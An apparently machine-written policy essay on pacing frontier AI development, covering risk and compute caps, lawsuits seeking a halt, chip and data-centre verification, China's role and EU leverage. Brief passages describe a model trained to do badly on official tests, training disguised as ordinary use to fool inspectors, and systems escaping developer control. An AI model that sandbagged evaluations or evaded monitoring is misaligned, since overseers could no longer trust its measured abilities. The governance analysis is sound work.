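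The rule would also remove the incentive to hide the best models. A company could sell a new model immediately but would have to wait before using it for its own research, so the public would probably see new capabilities before the company used them to speed up development. The EU AI Act carries roughly the opposite risk, since strict release rules could encourage internal use.

The group would prefer a cap on risk if governments could carry it out well. Outside assessors would estimate the chance that a company's work causes an existential catastrophe over the next month, and the company would have to keep that estimate below a limit. It could do so by slowing down, choosing a safer design, or monitoring its models better.

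The group's example limits each company to a risk of about 1% per month. Three companies at that limit would reach a combined risk of 40% after about 17 months. The group considers this "enormously high", and compares it with the American limit for aircraft of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. It proposes the figure because it assumes a 75% risk at full speed, and thinks 40% might be the best the United States could achieve alone while staying ahead of China. Even 40% exceeds the acceptable risk in Jones's model at a risk aversion of 2, with infinite wealth and doubled lifespans.

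Nobody can measure a monthly risk of 1% accurately enough for such a law. Assessors would be averaging opinions under heavy pressure from companies with billions at stake. A government could also use a flexible standard to punish a company it disliked. A rule based on shares of compute is cruder, but an auditor can check it by counting chips. That rule or the nine-month rule is therefore a better place to start.

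### Why a compute cap wears out

The MIRI treaty would prohibit training above 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a company would need approval and have to accept monitoring. Smaller runs would be unrestricted. The ban would cover even models that were already behind the frontier in 2025, such as DeepSeek-R1, which Scher and colleagues estimate took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train.

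Like the EU's threshold, a fixed cap gets weaker as methods improve. If better methods halve the compute needed for a given capability every year, a developer who stays under the cap can do after three years what would have taken 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 times the permitted compute at the start. Scher and colleagues use a faster estimate from 2024, in which the compute needed falls to a third each year. That gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 times after three years. Carlsmith's estimate and its range lead to similar or more extreme results:

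| Compute needed halves every | Gain after three years | What a cap of 10^24 FLOP must fall to |
|---|---|---|
| 14 months (slow end of Carlsmith's range) | 6 times | 1.7 × 10^23 |
| 12 months (simple example) | 8 times | 1.3 × 10^23 |
| 8 months (Carlsmith's central estimate) | 23 times | 4.4 × 10^22 |
| 7.6 months (Scher and colleagues) | 27 times | 3.7 × 10^22 |
| 5 months (fast end of Carlsmith's range) | 147 times | 6.8 × 10^21 |

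The true rate may be higher now that AI does more of the research. The recent fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss isn't enough to calculate a new rate, because it may reflect more computing power as well as better methods.

Lowering the cap on a fixed schedule would help only if progress were steady. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that a single invention, the transformer (the design behind today's language models), cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to almost two years of normal progress. A treaty body that adjusted the cap every year could find the existing cap already far too high.

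The treaty therefore also restricts research, which the proposal admits is normally a bad idea. The treaty lets anyone own up to 16 H100s, Nvidia chips that together cost about $500,000 in 2025, without placing them in a monitored facility. If each performs 400 trillion operations a second, 16 of them need almost five years to reach 10^24 FLOP. After three years of progress at the rate above, they could train an equally capable model in about 67 days. Eventually ordinary computers would be enough, and no government could inspect them all without intolerable surveillance.

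But enforcing a research ban also requires surveillance. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, and would check on them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. That seems workable for a few years, but the treaty could last for decades, and by then many more people, or an AI system, might have the skills.

A limit on capability itself, like the one OpenAI's chief scientist proposed, would not lose its effect in this way. But nobody knows exactly what a model can do until after training, when the danger may already exist. A company could also train a model to do badly on the official tests. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably catch this by giving the model extra training on the tested tasks and seeing whether hidden abilities appear. Compute and capability limits work better together,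 because the regulator can use planned compute to choose which projects to watch and measured capability to decide when they must stop.

### Asking a court for a halt

Courts could act before Congress does. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division under California's law against unfair competition. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the nonprofits call unlawful, including recursive self-improvement, developing superintelligence, and deploying systems that can escape their developers' control. The nonprofits also argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, a legal term for harm to the health or safety of the community.

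Much of their evidence comes from the defendants. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that AI goes "really, really badly". It also cites Anthropic's warning to investors that the entire insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. These statements make it hard for the companies to call the danger imaginary, but they don't establish which precautions would be enough. If the statements lead to a court order, other executives may keep their worries to themselves.

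The nonprofits also have to show that they have the right to sue. Since 2004, private plaintiffs under this law have had to show that they lost money or property because of the unfair practice. The nonprofits may be able to pass this test, because California's Supreme Court has accepted that an organisation can do so by diverting staff and resources to fight the practice.

Even a victory would produce a rather blunt limit, because the order would bind only the defendants and a judge without technical staff would have to decide when they could resume. A narrower order is easier to imagine. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that Florida asked a judge in September to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. Eight other states want OpenAI to stop developing self-improving models unless it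 can ensure that they are aligned with human values. After Florida's request, OpenAI announced that it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards, though the lawsuit may not have been the reason. Florida's motion was still pending in mid-November.

Another lawsuit accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division of illegally agreeing to slow AI down, Bot Mutiny reports. The same companies also face a case for going too fast. A statute could settle the legal questions in both cases, so the companies have a good reason to want one.

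### How inspectors could check compliance

Chips are the easiest place to start, because very few companies can make advanced ones and frontier training takes thousands of them. Governments could record each new chip at the factory and track it to a data centre. They would also have to find the chips already sold, using sales records, electricity consumption, inspections and whistleblowers.

Inspectors at a data centre would need to know whether its chips are running an existing model or training a new one. This can be hard to tell, because a model's many attempts at a task during reinforcement learning look much like ordinary use. A company could also pay a customer to generate those attempts and then buy back the results. The AI Futures Project would therefore forbid companies from buying AI-generated data from outside or training on their customers' data.

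Auditors inside the company could read records and talk to staff to check whether such rules work in practice. The group thinks these auditors and government enforcement should be enough within one country. Between rival states, it wants more reliable checks built into the hardware, because a government can tamper with equipment in ways a company probably can't.

Researchers are fairly confident that inspectors could detect large, open violations, but much less confident about small or secret ones. Scher and colleagues call verification practical but expect inspectors to need continuing physical access at first, because remote checks are at an early stage and a determined owner could probably get around them. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, makes pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics so that its conclusions do not depend on good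 luck. Nobody has yet tested a complete system on two rival countries.

Supporters of Plan A are the most optimistic. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* estimates that about 99% of the relevant computing power is in large data centres that countries could declare. Verification would add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new centre. It argues that a secret project using smuggled chips couldn't keep up with the open projects.

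That reassurance holds for Plan A, in which the open projects eventually resume, but not for a long halt, during which a small secret project can overtake everyone else. Under the MIRI treaty, a hidden site with 1,000 of the chips in the example above could exceed the cap in about a month. The chips would cost roughly $31 million and draw between one and two megawatts, so the site would be easier to hide than a frontier data centre. The resulting model would be well behind today's best, so one violation would not be a disaster, but the danger would grow as secret researchers improved their methods. A strict, lasting halt therefore needs much better verification than a slowdown does.

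Plan A's weak point is a collapse of the deal. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* explains that countries would keep building data centres, so a collapse could set off a very fast race. To prevent this, China would put its new data centres in Canada, and the United States would put its own in Mongolia. If the deal failed, each side could seize the other's sites, but the owner would destroy its chips first. The summary calls this "mutually assured compute destruction". It is an ingenious answer to the overhang problem, but it would require both governments to place their most valuable technology within a rival's reach. A critic in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* adds that the plan has detailed rules for making compute visible but no actual procedures for making decisions, which the two governments would need in order to agree on what to forbid.

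### Would China take part?

China publicly says that countries should govern AI together, and in July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a global organisation for AI cooperation. But the Chinese government has also called the American proposal to slow AI a Cold War tactic, and it opposes US restrictions on selling China advanced chips. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, which doesn't speak for the government, treats Anthropic's safety proposals as part of a wider political strategy. It also notes that a real pause would need leading developers in different countries to stop under the same conditions, so both the United States and China would have to join.

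In September 2026, during a state visit, the White House moved to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, a step Amodei welcomes in his November essay. A hotline doesn't limit the pace of AI, but it could stop one country from mistaking an escaped agent for a deliberate attack. The United States and the Soviet Union opened a hotline in 1963 and first agreed to limit their missiles nine years later, a delay that would be far too long at AI's present speed.

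People who want cooperation disagree about whether the United States should keep restricting China's access to chips. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that it should. The company thinks tighter controls could secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months, and that talks on safety go best from a position of strength. A narrow lead would pressure developers in both countries to skip precautions. The controls seem to have had a large effect. An analysis cited by Anthropic found that Huawei would produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it would benefit from the policy it recommends.

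In *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, Ryan (2026) replies that a closed group can't verify what happens outside it and can't expect outsiders to obey rules they had no part in writing. An engineered disease would not stop at the coalition's borders. He points out that the nuclear treaties included rivals as well as friends, but concedes that verification can fail, as it did in 2001 when the United States walked away from talks on inspecting biological weapons programmes.

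Export controls and a common ceiling conflict less than they seem to. China, like Europe, would gain from a ceiling, and its leaders should find one more attractive the further behind China is. Export controls also require governments to know where chips go, which inspectors would need to know anyway. But the controls encourage smuggling, and smuggled chips are the hardest to monitor. The controls also give Beijing reason to suspect that any agreement is meant to keep China behind permanently. Offering to relax some controls in return for inspections would ease that suspicion more than promising to talk about safety once the American lead is secure.

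If China refuses, the United States could still slow down alone for about a year before losing its lead, by the AI Futures Project's estimates. The project puts the American lead at four to eight months but thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American development halted, because Chinese developers learn so much from American models. Scher and colleagues estimate that a unilateral pause could last only about six months.

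### What the EU could do alone

The EU can't order a company in San Francisco to stop training, but it could make access to its market depend on how the company develops its models everywhere. A new law might bar a company from selling a frontier model in Europe if it had used the model for AI research within, say, three months of finishing it. Such a law would cover internal use, which the AI Act might not cover.

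A company would have to choose between following the rule and losing its European customers. If Europe provides 20% of its revenue, it should accept the rule as long as slowing down would cost it less than that. Slowing down would cost fairly little if all its rivals accepted too, since none would fall behind, but much more if one of them left Europe and continued at full speed. The threat of losing the European market therefore works best for a limit mild enough that no company would leave to escape it. The US government might also retaliate with tariffs or by cutting off models again.

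Europe's other source of power is the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines needed to produce the most advanced chips. Anthropic says China can't make enough good chips partly because it lacks these machines. If the Netherlands stopped all exports of them, growth in the world's computing power would eventually slow.

Restricting exports of ASML's chipmaking machines would be a poor way to pace AI. Existing machines would keep running for years, so the effect would come late, and the same machines make chips for phones and cars. The Dutch government grants the export licences, so the EU could not act without it. ASML also depends on American parts, so the US could easily retaliate. The machines are more useful as a reason to include Europe in negotiations. Plan A would eventually bring in every country that controls part of the chip supply chain.

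The EU could start work on verification without waiting for other countries. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends that countries with national AI institutes jointly develop the technical capacity for it. Europe has public supercomputers on which engineers could test whether an inspector can tell training from ordinary use, and whether a dishonest operator can fool the inspector. The results would be useful to the US and China even if neither is ready to sign an agreement yet.
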